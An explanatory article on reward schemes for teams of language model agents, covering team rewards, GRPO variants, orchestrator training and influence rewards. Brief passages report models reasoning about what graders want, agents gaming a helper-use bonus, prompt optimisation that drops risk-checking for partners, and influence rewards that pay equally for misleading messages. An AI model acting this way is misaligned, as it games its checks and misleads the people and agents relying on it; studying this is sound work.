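# Multi-agent reinforcement learning incentives applied to teams of language model agents

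## What are multi-agent reward schemes, and how can they be applied to language model agents?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is any program that observes its situation and picks actions. A multi-agent reward scheme is the rule that turns what the group did into a number for each agent to learn from. The rule may reward everyone for one joint result, reward each agent for its own result, or add bonuses and penalties that depend on how the others fared. Researchers devised the best-known rules for small neural networks playing simple games. Since about late 2024, they have also been applying them to teams of large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) that divide long tasks such as research or programming among themselves.

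### Policies, rewards and advantages

An agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent observes. In current systems, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The reward is a score for what happened, such as a point for collecting an apple in a game, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A rollout is one complete run, and the return is the sum of its rewards.

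Policy gradient methods train the network in a loop. They run the current policy, score the rollouts and shift the weights a little, then start again. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an update rule that, in simplified notation, comes to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \, M \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the policy's weights, α is a small number that sets the step size, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make this action more likely. The multiplier M measures how good the outcome was. A positive M makes the action more likely in future, and a negative M makes it less likely.

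Using the return itself as the multiplier works badly. If every rollout of a game earns between 90 and 100 points, training raises the probability of every action, including the mistakes. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the average return expected from that situation, and use the difference, called the advantage, as the multiplier. A rollout that earns 92 points when the baseline is 95 has an advantage of −3, so training makes its actions less likely.

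The update contains no information about which action earned the reward. A single agent can still learn by averaging over many rollouts, because good actions appear more often in high-return rollouts. Learning is harder for several agents training together, because each agent's return also depends on the other agents' behavior, which keeps changing.

### Shared results and conflicting interests

In a fully cooperative task, every agent receives the same reward, based on their joint result. No agent can gain at another's expense, so the difficulties are coordinating and working out who contributed. Other tasks give each agent an individual reward, so their interests can conflict. In the standard example, two agents, A and B, each choose whether to help with a shared chore or shirk. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

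| | B helps | B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A shirks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by shirking whether B helps (4 instead of 3) or shirks (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both shirk and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had helped. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to any number of players. Each player must get a higher reward when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and a higher reward than a lone cooperator gets among defectors. Players must also have a temptation to defect, which the paper divides into greed (exploiting cooperators is more rewarding than joining them) and fear (defecting is more rewarding than being exploited). The game in the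 table above has both. Lowering the 4s to 2 leaves only fear, which makes the game Stag Hunt, while raising the 0s to 2 instead leaves only greed, which makes it Chicken.

A different reward scheme can remove the dilemma without changing the chore. Suppose each agent receives a team reward equal to the sum of both payoffs. Helping now raises A's reward from 4 to 6 if B helps, and from 2 to 4 if B shirks, so A should help either way. However, both agents receive the same reward no matter who did the work. With two agents this may be tolerable, but in a large group the variation produced by all the others can easily hide the effect of one agent's effort.

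### Small agents in grid worlds

Much of the research on these dilemmas used two games, Cleanup and Harvest, which Hughes and colleagues describe in detail. Five agents move around a two-dimensional grid and earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself and has eight to ten possible actions for moving, rotating and firing beams. One type of beam fines the target 50 points and takes 1 point from the agent that fires it.

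In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and waste accumulates in a separate body of water. The waste slows the growth of apples and stops it completely at a certain level. Every episode starts just beyond that level, so at least one agent has to leave the field and clean before any can eat. Each agent does best by staying among the apples while others clean, but if they all stay, none of them earns anything.

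Harvest requires agents to show restraint rather than do work. An apple grows back faster when more uneaten apples are nearby. The chance per time step is 5% with three or more apples within two squares, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. If the agents eat every apple in a patch, none grow back there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but if they all do so, the group destroys its supply of apples.

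The agents in these experiments were neural networks that began with no knowledge of apples, waste or each other, and learned everything from the reward by a policy gradient method. When Hughes and colleagues rewarded each agent only for the apples it collected, the group failed to find a good outcome in either game. Agents of this kind cannot read a rule or a promise, so an incentive can affect their behavior only through training.

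This line of work produced four families of schemes. Team reward gives every agent the same reward, based on the joint result. A well-known problem is the lazy agent, which receives the reward even though its output hardly affects the result. Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues borrowed from behavioural economics, keeps individual rewards and subtracts a penalty when an agent has less than the others (envy) or more (guilt). An influence reward is a bonus for actions or messages that change what other agents do or believe. Credit assignment methods estimate how much each agent contributed to the team's result, often by comparing that result with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently or been absent.

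### Teams of language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when surrounding software, called the harness, lets it use tools such as a web search or a code interpreter and feeds the results back to it. A team is several agents that can exchange text.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a system trained at the company General Reasoning. One agent, the CEO, receives the task, plans an organisation and hires up to eight specialists, giving each a role, such as "Data Engineer", and a description of that role. The CEO can hire and fire throughout. The agents share a file system and a message board with channels and direct messages. Agents see new messages at the start of their next turn, so messages never interrupt them.

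All nine agents run on the same weights. One of them acts as a data engineer because of its context, which includes the role description, the task and what has happened to it so far. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) complain in *ExRole* that roles in most such systems are hand-written labels in prompts, with no connection to what the model has learned. Other designs use separate models for different roles, or train only one of the agents. For Kimi K2.5, the Chinese company Moonshot trained the orchestrator, the agent that splits up the task and directs the others, and froze the weights of the subagents. Zarov and colleagues report that Moonshot gave two reasons, instability and the difficulty of telling which agent deserved credit.

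*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists seven differences between teams of language model agents and earlier multi-agent systems, such as the five networks in an apple field, several of which directly affect rewards. The number of agents is no longer fixed, since an orchestrator may create them during a task (up to 100 in Kimi K2.5). Agents have different roles, so their rewards and contributions are hard to compare. They communicate in free-form text, whereas earlier agents had at most a narrow channel of numbers or symbols. An action can be a message, a tool call or the creation of another agent, so there is no short list of possible actions.

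An action can be a single token or the model's whole response in a turn. For tasks with many turns, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), another survey, treats the whole response as the action and notes that credit must then be divided first among turns and then among the tokens within each turn. In one software repair setup that the survey cites, a single agent averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, and often the only feedback was a pass or fail at the end.

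### The GRPO advantage

The usual way to train language models on such outcomes is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict the baseline, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO does away with it. It runs the same task several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline:

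$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

G is the number of rollouts in the group, r_i is the reward of rollout i, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Every token the model wrote in rollout i receives the same advantage.

Take four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5, so the differences from it are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each squared difference is 0.25, their average is 0.25, and the square root of that gives a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing, the four advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the tokens of the first and last rollouts more likely and those of the middle two less likely. (Some software divides by G − 1 when averaging the squares. The advantages then shrink to about ±0.87, with the same signs.)

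Dividing by the standard deviation matters when successes are rare. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the one success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four rollouts succeed or all fail, every difference from the mean is zero, so the group's rewards provide no learning signal. Groups are larger in practice, and *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question.

For a team, the natural step is to treat a run of the whole team as one rollout. Zarov and colleagues did this with groups of 16 rollouts. Their clipping rule, which limits how much a single update can change the model, differed from GRPO's, but they used the same kind of group-relative advantage and applied it to every token that any agent in the organisation wrote. If the four rollouts above were team runs, a specialist that sat idle in the first would get +1 along with the agents that solved the task, and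 one that worked carefully in the second would get −1 because another agent spoiled the result. Like tool results, messages an agent receives from others do not count as its own actions, so a message trains only the agent that wrote it.

### Three routes for an incentive

With grid-world agents there was one way to introduce an incentive. A language model can also read, which opens two more.

The first and long-established way to apply a reward scheme is to change the model's weights by reinforcement learning. Zarov and colleagues wanted their model to practise working in organisations, so they subtracted a penalty from the reward of any rollout that hired fewer specialists than its budget allowed. This kind of penalty works even if the prompt doesn't mention it and the model has no goal of avoiding it. It enters the calculation only as part of r_i, where it lowers the advantage of rollouts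 with too few specialists, and the update then makes whatever the model did in those rollouts less likely.

A language model may still guess a reward that it isn't shown, because large language models know a good deal about how developers train them. Researchers at OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task would be rewarded, graded or overseen as some of their reinforcement learning went on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, also cites training checkpoints of several leading models that reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted, without special prompting. So a language model can think about a hidden reward, which the agents in Cleanup could not do.

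The second approach states the payoffs in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. This avoids the expense of retraining and takes effect at once, but the payoffs influence behaviour only if the model both understands them and acts on them. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested both in a game in which an agent can give up a reward of its own, and pay a fee, to uncover a danger that threatens its partner. Five models identified the better-paying option at least 99.7% of the time, but they behaved quite differently. In cases where helping would benefit the team but leave the helper worse off, Fable 5 helped 97.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 46.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when the payoff fell just short of the break-even point. A training reward that favoured selfishness would have kept pushing all of them in the same direction, whereas the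 response to payoffs stated in a prompt depends on habits formed in earlier training.

The third route is to have software rewrite the prompts and keep the versions that raise a score. The weights stay fixed, and the agents need only the resulting instructions, not the score. In *LangMARL* (2026), for instance, each agent's policy is a piece of text, such as an instruction to concentrate on supplying the chef with ingredients. A language model acting as critic assigns credit by using the record of the whole team's run and the team reward to identify which agent's actions led to the outcome. The system then revises the texts accordingly.

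Rewriting prompts, like training, rewards whatever raises the score. Malenfant applied GEPA, a prompt optimiser that has a model review its own scored attempts and propose better instructions, to Muse Spark 1.1 in the same game. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which agents paid to uncover the danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the games used to rewrite the prompts, the option that looked most valuable was always the dangerous one, so the agents could avoid it without asking anyone. When Malenfant kept the new prompts but removed that pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when the least valuable option became the dangerous one, it fell to zero.

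## Does one shared reward train a team of language models well?

A team reward is the usual starting point for training several language models together because it takes the least work to set up. A coding team needs one test suite, run on the finished program, and a research team needs one check of the final answer. The developer doesn't have to decide what each plan or message is worth by itself. The agents also have no reward to compete over, since they all receive the same one.

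Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that individual rewards are worse than a joint reward. Individual rewards need careful manual design, and developers rarely justify them well. Badly matched rewards can also set agents against each other, as when a tester agent earns points for every failure it finds and a coder agent for every test it passes. With a joint reward, agents can specialise as the task requires without anyone specifying how.

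### A good plan and a bad solution

The drawback is that all work in a run gets the same signal, whether it is good, bad or, for a lazy agent, almost absent. Suppose a planner writes a plan and a solver carries it out. Half the plans are good and lead to a correct answer 60% of the time, while the rest are poor and succeed 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.4. If we don't divide by the standard deviation, a success has an advantage of +0.6 and a failure −0.4.

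When the planner picks the right method but the solver makes an arithmetic slip, the run earns a reward of 0, so training makes the good plan less likely along with the slip. This happens to 40% of good plans. And 20% of poor plans get +0.6 because the solver finds the answer anyway.

The signal is still correct on average. A good plan's expected advantage is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = +0.20, and a poor plan's is −0.20. However, the advantage of any single good plan has a standard deviation of about 0.49. Averaging over about 24 runs with good plans reduces the random error to half the size of the signal. Learning takes even longer in a larger team, where each agent has less effect on the result.

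Researchers still train teams with one shared reward. *DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for teams without a central coordinator, includes a GRPO method that does this, with eight runs per task.

### MAGRPO, the plain version

Liu and colleagues first posted their algorithm, Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization (MAGRPO), in August 2025. Later papers such as *MAS-OPD* (2026) use it as a baseline.

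1. Each agent has its own weights and receives its own prompt for the same task.
2. Every agent writes G responses. The first response from each agent together form the first joint response, the second responses form the second, and so on.
3. The environment gives each joint response one reward.
4. If the task has more turns, each of the G runs continues separately, and any feedback goes into the agents' next prompts.
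5. After the last turn, the algorithm computes a return for each turn of each run and subtracts the group's average.

In symbols, for run g at turn t of H turns:

$$R_t^{(g)} = \sum_{\tau=t}^{H-1} r_\tau^{(g)}, \qquad \hat{A}_t^{(g)} = R_t^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_t^{(j)}$$

The return at a turn counts only rewards from that turn onwards. If a run earns 0.3 in the first turn and 0.8 in the second, its return is 1.1 at the first turn and 0.8 at the second. Subtracting a group average of 0.9 at both turns gives advantages of +0.2 and −0.1. The advantage can therefore differ between turns, but within a turn it is the same for all agents. MAGRPO doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation. It also doesn't need a central critic, which is a network that predicts the whole team's return. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes such critics as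 resource-intensive and unstable for models of this kind.

Liu and colleagues tested MAGRPO on writing and coding. In one writing task, two small Qwen3-1.7B models summarised a Reddit post, one briefly and one in detail. The reward combined the lengths of the two summaries, how much vocabulary they shared, and the number of transition words. The trained pair scored 94.5% on the normalised reward scale. The same two models, untrained and writing in parallel, scored 23.2%, and a single untrained model with 4 billion weights scored 36.7%. In a second task, the models expanded a paper's abstract into an introduction. The trained pair scored 93.1%, but an untrained pair in which one writer could read the other's text scored 87.7%.

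The untrained models had no exposure to this reward, and a request for two summaries gives no hint that transition words earn points. The results show that a team reward can teach two models to hit a joint target, but they provide little evidence about whether the writing improved.

The coding tests are more informative because they ran the programs. One Qwen2.5-Coder-3B model wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, without seeing each other's code. The reward rose in levels for correct structure, then valid syntax, then passing tests, with a final bonus if the main function made proper use of the helper. HumanEval is a standard set of 164 programming problems. Liu and colleagues built CoopHumanEval from problems that divide well.

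| Share of tests passed (%) | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Two 3B models, untrained, in parallel | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, several turns with error reports | 68.4 | 75.0 |
| One 7B model, untrained | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| One 7B model, fine-tuned with GRPO | 65.6 | 66.7 |

Training clearly taught the pair to coordinate, adding 19 and 31 points in the one-turn setting. The one-turn pair scored 4 points lower than the trained single model of similar total size on HumanEval and 4.5 points higher on CoopHumanEval. The multi-turn pair scored higher than the single model on both, but it received error reports that the single model did not.

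Some HumanEval problems, such as finding the length of a string, are too simple to divide between agents. Liu and colleagues found that training on these problems pushed the agents towards writing main functions that merely wrapped the helper. The bonus for using the helper probably encouraged this, since calling the helper could earn the bonus even when one function would have been enough.

The experiments leave out the comparison that would test the argument for team reward, which is to train the same pair with individual rewards or with credit divided between them. (C3, a later method that values a message by re-running the team, does use MAGRPO as a comparison.)

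### AT-GRPO: comparing only what is comparable

GRPO's baseline is fair only if all the responses in a group answer the same prompt. In MAGRPO this is true in the first turn, but later prompts differ because each run has its own history. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, illustrate this problem with the example of a coder and a tester that revise their work over successive turns. The coder's second prompt contains its earlier code and the tests it failed. A weak fix to nearly working code can then score higher than an excellent fix to badly broken code, so training can favor the weak fix only because it started from better code.

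The obvious remedy, comparing only responses by the same agent in the same turn with the same history, fails after the first turn if each run proceeds separately. No two runs then share a history, so each group contains only one response. That response's reward equals the group average, so its advantage is always zero.

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, AT-GRPO (for "agent- and turn-wise"), therefore branches at every step. The agent writes several candidate responses to the same prompt (four in the experiments). The system scores them and computes their advantages relative to one another. It then carries out the highest-scoring candidate, and the next agent continues from there.

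Branching also helps with credit assignment. The four candidates share everything that happened earlier, so a teammate's earlier mistake lowers all four scores and cancels out when the scores are compared. But the method needs a useful score immediately after each action. It also assumes, as Zhao and colleagues state in their justification, that the candidate with the best score now is best for the final result. A plan that helps only three turns later would lose to one that looks better immediately.

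AT-GRPO's reward isn't purely a team reward either. Agent i at turn t receives

$$r_{t,i} = \alpha \, r_t^{\text{team}} + r_{t,i}^{\text{loc}}$$

where the last term scores the agent's own job and α, which weights the team reward, was 1 throughout. In coding, the team reward is the share of reference tests that the program passes. The coder's own score gives 80% of its weight to the same share, 10% to code that compiles and 10% to code that runs without crashing. If the code compiles, runs and passes half the tests, the coder gets 0.5 + (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 1.1. The tester's own score depends mostly on whether a known-correct program passes the tests it wrote, so a tester with faulty tests earns less even when the coder does well.

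The table shows some of Zhao and colleagues' results for Qwen3 8B. Sudoku uses a 4×4 grid, Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Plan-Path involves finding a route across a grid with obstacles. The last four columns cover coding and mathematics benchmarks.

| Solved (%) | Sudoku | Sokoban | Plan-Path | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 48 | 9 | 12 | 22.8 | 15.8 | 18.3 | 55.0 |
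| Single agent, GRPO | 54 | 14 | 47 | 25.7 | 12.1 | 18.3 | 54.8 |
| Team, untrained | 72 | 16 | 71 | 28.0 | 17.6 | 36.6 | 56.5 |
| Team, plain GRPO | 99 | 30 | 96 | 24.2 | 10.3 | 33.3 | 53.2 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, separate weights | 99 | 98 | 96 | 33.1 | 18.1 | 57.0 | 56.6 |

The paper's main result is that accuracy on long planning tasks rose from 14.0–47.0% with single-agent reinforcement learning to 96.0–99.5%. The single-agent range excludes Sudoku, where the trained single agent reached 54%. The reported average gains are smaller in coding (3.87–7.62%) and mathematics (9.0–17.93%).

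### Were the single agents given a fair chance?

In the three puzzles, the team included an agent that wrote and ran programs, while the single agent could only choose moves. A standard search algorithm can easily find a route across a small grid, and Zhao and colleagues report that the tool agent learned to write such algorithms. Even the untrained team solved 71% of Plan-Path, compared with 47% for the trained single agent. The baselines don't include a single agent that can run code before it moves, which would be the natural control. The same imbalance affects the mathematics results.

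Compute was unequal too, though not always in the team's favour. In the coding task, the single agent answered once while the team had up to four turns, and a training iteration took about 10 minutes for the team and 5 for the single agent. In the games, the team collected rollouts faster (1.5 minutes against 2.8) because it solved puzzles early instead of running out of turns. Zhao and colleagues also gave the single agent extra turns to revise its own code or mathematics. This mostly made it worse, and its LiveCodeBench score after training fell from 25.7% to 16.8%. But the agent had no test results or second opinion to guide its revisions, so this shows only that extra turns don't help without new information.

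Comparing the trained team with the same team before training measures the effect of training more cleanly, and *MAS-OPD* also uses this comparison. By that measure, the separately trained 8B agents gained 82 points on Sokoban and 25 on Plan-Path. The average gain was only 2.6 points across the three coding benchmarks in the paper and 10.2 points in mathematics. Nearly all of the mathematics gain came from two editions of AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year.

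The benefit of the new grouping over plain GRPO varied by task. On Sudoku and Plan-Path, plain GRPO did equally well. On Sokoban, plain GRPO reached 30%, compared with 98% with the new grouping. In coding and mathematics, plain GRPO often left the team worse than before training. On CodeContests, for example, the team's score fell from 17.6% to 10.3%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to mixing different histories in one baseline.

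In their most useful test of team reward, Zhao and colleagues removed hints from the local scores and rewarded only the team's success and valid formatting of each agent's output. In Plan-Path, the hints had come close to giving away the answer, because the planner got most of its local score for moves on a shortest path. Without them, accuracy on Plan-Path fell only from 93% to 89% for a team sharing one set of weights, and the other two puzzles lost at most 3 points. So on short tasks with a reliable checker, a shared success signal can do almost as well as detailed rewards for each role, provided that training compares responses fairly.

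The agents also had to learn together. With the smaller Qwen3 1.7B on Plan-Path, agents trained alone and then combined solved 16% of the tasks, while agents trained as a team solved 96%. Swapping the roles of the two team-trained models cut their score to 6%. In one Sokoban example, the tool agent computed a path for the box. Before training, the planner followed that path itself and walked into a wall, but after training it went behind the box and pushed.

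### Dr. MAS: agents with different average rewards

Even when every agent receives the same reward, one baseline may not suit them all. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a team of three agents to answer questions using a search engine. A verifier checks whether the team has enough evidence and calls a search agent if it doesn't. Once the team has enough, an answer agent writes the response. The search agent therefore acts in only some runs, and the average reward in those runs may differ from the average across the whole group.

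Suppose the team answers the same question ten times and succeeds eight times. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The answer agent acts once in every run, so its rewards have the same mean and standard deviation. The verifier calls the search agent in only four runs, once in each, and two of those runs succeed, so the search agent's rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

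| Search agent's advantage | After a success | After a failure | Average over its four calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mean and standard deviation | +0.5 | −2.0 | −0.75 |
| Its own mean and standard deviation | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

With the team's figures, most of the search agent's training consists of large pushes away from whatever it did in the failed runs. In theory, a constant error in the baseline cancels out over enough samples and leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. But each update becomes larger and noisier. Feng and colleagues prove that the expected squared size of agent k's update grows with

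$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

plus a correction that they found to be usually small. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the whole group, and μ_k and σ_k are those for the steps at which agent k acts. For the search agent above, the factor is (0.25 + 0.09) / 0.16, or about 2.1. For the answer agent it is 1.

The fix is to give each agent its own baseline:

$$\hat{A}_{i,k} = \frac{R_i - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

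R_i is still the team's reward for run i. The factor becomes 1 for every agent. If an agent acts three times in one run, that run's reward enters the agent's average three times.

Plain GRPO did worst with a team of three separate Qwen2.5-7B models, which learned to stop calling the search agent and averaged 28.0% across seven question sets. The same team averaged 43.8% with per-agent baselines. Correcting only the mean gave 39.1% and correcting only the standard deviation gave 42.9%, so differences between agents in the spread of rewards mattered more than differences in the average.

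The abstract reports gains of 15.2% on search and 5.6% on mathematics, but these are relative increases, equal to about 5.3 and 3.2 percentage points. Most of the search gain also comes from repairing the one team that collapsed. In the other three search settings, the gain was between about 1 and 2.4 points. Per-agent baselines look like an easy way to prevent an occasional collapse, with a modest benefit the rest of the time. The repaired team beat a single 7B agent trained with GRPO, which scored 42.1%, by 1.7 points, a much smaller margin than in Zhao and colleagues' puzzles.

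Per-agent baselines don't identify which agent deserves credit. If the solver carries out a good plan badly, the planner's advantage still goes down, though by a better-scaled amount. Feng and colleagues list credit assignment across agents and turns among the remaining problems.

### Training only the orchestrator

Another option is to train only the orchestrator, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls the method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). The orchestrator can run several subagents at once. These are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treats their reports as information from the environment, like search results. Moonshot chose this approach because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent did. To save compute, training starts with small subagents and moves to larger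 ones.

The reward has three terms:

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1 \, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 \, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term scores the result of the whole task. The first rewards creating subagents, because an untrained orchestrator tends to do everything itself and never learns whether delegation would help, a problem Moonshot calls "serial collapse". Rewarding subagent creation can lead the orchestrator to create many subagents without dividing the task sensibly, so the middle term rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so only the task result counts at the end.

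Moonshot also chose training tasks that favour delegation and that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searches across many independent sources. The prompts don't include any instruction for the orchestrator to work in parallel.

That limit counts what Moonshot calls critical steps:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right)$$

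At each stage t, the formula adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator spends one step creating three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage total is 31. Splitting the same 52 steps of work among them as 17, 17 and 18 reduces the total to 19. Adding five subagents to the original three, each repeating another's search for 8 steps, leaves the total at 31, so the orchestrator gains nothing from redundant subagents.

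Zhang describes this measure as penalising pseudo-parallel work, but the formula only weakly deters it. The five redundant subagents neither save nor add critical steps, but they use 40 extra steps of computation that someone has to pay for. The measure rewards finishing sooner, so a developer who also wants to limit computing costs needs a separate charge for total work.

Freezing the subagents avoids two difficulties. Training can't reward or punish a subagent for another agent's work if the subagent isn't learning. The orchestrator also learns with teammates whose behaviour doesn't change, apart from the planned change to larger models. But the subagents never learn to write better reports for this orchestrator. In Zhao and colleagues' Plan-Path experiment, joint training took the team from 16% to 96%.

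The orchestrator also has a credit assignment problem, because every token it writes in a run gets the same advantage. If one subagent out of twenty finds the answer and the others contribute nothing, all twenty decisions to create a subagent get the same positive signal. Similarly, a sensible delegation gets a negative signal when a frozen subagent does the task badly.

### Was the extra agent worth creating?

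Moonshot's results show that a swarm can help. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, K2.5 scored 78.4% with subagents and 60.6% alone. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, it scored 79.0% with subagents and 72.7% alone, and the swarm reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. But part of the gain comes from memory, because each subagent starts with an empty context while a single agent eventually fills its own. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its accumulated history, it scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, which cut the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. These comparisons also don't separate the effect of training the orchestrator with PARL from the effect of giving it subagents, and Zhang notes that Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

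Running many agents at once doesn't guarantee saving time. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested models as orchestrators and measured the average number of subagents running at once and the time saved compared with running them one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer and saved at least as much time.

The benefit also depends on the task and on how good a single agent is. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), parallel subagents raised scores on randomly chosen tasks only slightly, at several times the cost. With GPT-5.6 Sol, adding one sentence to a single agent's prompt recovered part of that gain at a fraction of the cost. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent worked longer than the team before stopping. But on three hard tasks with budgets of up to 20 hours of agent time, teams eventually overtook the single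 agent at equal cost, unless their code broke. A fixed bonus for creating subagents would therefore be wrong for many tasks, which supports Moonshot's decision to phase out its bonus.

Two later papers try other ways of making delegation worthwhile. In *History Matters* (2026), a learned policy decides whether to hand a task to another agent, and it has to weigh ability against price because stronger agents cost more to call. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) returns to training the main agent and its subagents together. It measures critical steps, but its reward depends only on the final outcome. It passes the team's advantage to the subagents according to how much their reports contributed.

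## Should agents be rewarded for influencing one another?

One possible remedy for lazy agents is to reward each agent for influencing the others. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in Cleanup and Harvest. Agents kept their individual reward for apples and could also earn a bonus when their actions changed what another agent was about to do. Researchers have since adapted the idea to language models, to discourage laziness and to teach agents to send useful messages.

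### How the influence reward works

Suppose agent k has just acted and agent j is about to. The training software looks up the probability that j's policy gives to each possible action after k's move. It then works out the same probabilities for other moves that k could have made, and averages them according to how likely each move was. The average shows how j would behave without knowing what k did. The bonus measures how far j's actual probabilities are from this average:

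$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\, p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j) \;\big\|\; p(a^j \mid s^j) \,\big]$$

$$p(a^j \mid s^j) = \sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a^j \mid \tilde a^k, s^j)\; p(\tilde a^k \mid s^j)$$

Here s^j is what agent j observes and ã^k is a counterfactual action of agent k. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution, P, differs from another, Q. It equals the sum of P ln(P/Q) over all outcomes, in units called nats, and is zero when the two are identical. The agent's full reward is αe + βc, where e is its reward from the game and α and β are weights.

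The bonus, averaged over k's actions, equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action helps predict the other. Agents that ignore each other have zero mutual information, so the bonus favours agents whose behaviour is linked.

Jaques and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, some agents earned the bonus through their ordinary moves, and the software read the other agents' probabilities directly from their networks. In the second, every agent could also send one symbol per time step. The part of the network that chose symbols earned the bonus, while the part that chose moves learned only from the game. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others and used its own predictions to calculate the bonus, so no agent needed access to another's network.

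| Final collective reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through moves | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through symbols | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat individual reward in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The scores come from the best settings found in a search, with five training runs each.

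In one Cleanup run, an influencer learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so other agents could tell from its movement that there was an apple outside their own view. The symbols seem to have carried useful information too. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more influenced by the symbols also earned more from the game, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The best setting in Cleanup trained the choice of symbols on influence alone.

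### Misleading pays as well as helping

The obvious objection is that an agent can influence others without helping them. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that agents receive the reward for affecting others whether or not the effect helps anyone.

Take a planner that sends a solver one of two messages, each half the time. After the first, the solver answers correctly with probability 0.9, and after the second, with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the influence of the first message is

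$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

The second message gives the same sum with the two terms swapped, so the planner also earns 0.37 when it makes the answer worse instead of better.

The problem gets worse if the planner is usually helpful. Suppose it sends the good message nine times out of ten. The solver's average chance of success is then 0.82, and the good message raises it only slightly, so that message earns about 0.03 nats, while the bad message earns 1.24. If the solver kept following the advice, influence alone would push the planner back towards an even mix of good and bad messages. The problem is smaller when an agent reports facts that the listener can't see, as the apple-seeking influencer did, because honest reports then vary with the facts.

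Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that agents might influence each other in uncooperative ways, but argued that this is avoided when the influence comes through messages. The listener learns only from the game, so it can learn to ignore messages that don't help it, and a speaker that lies repeatedly would lose its influence. They added that this might not hold if agents met only once.

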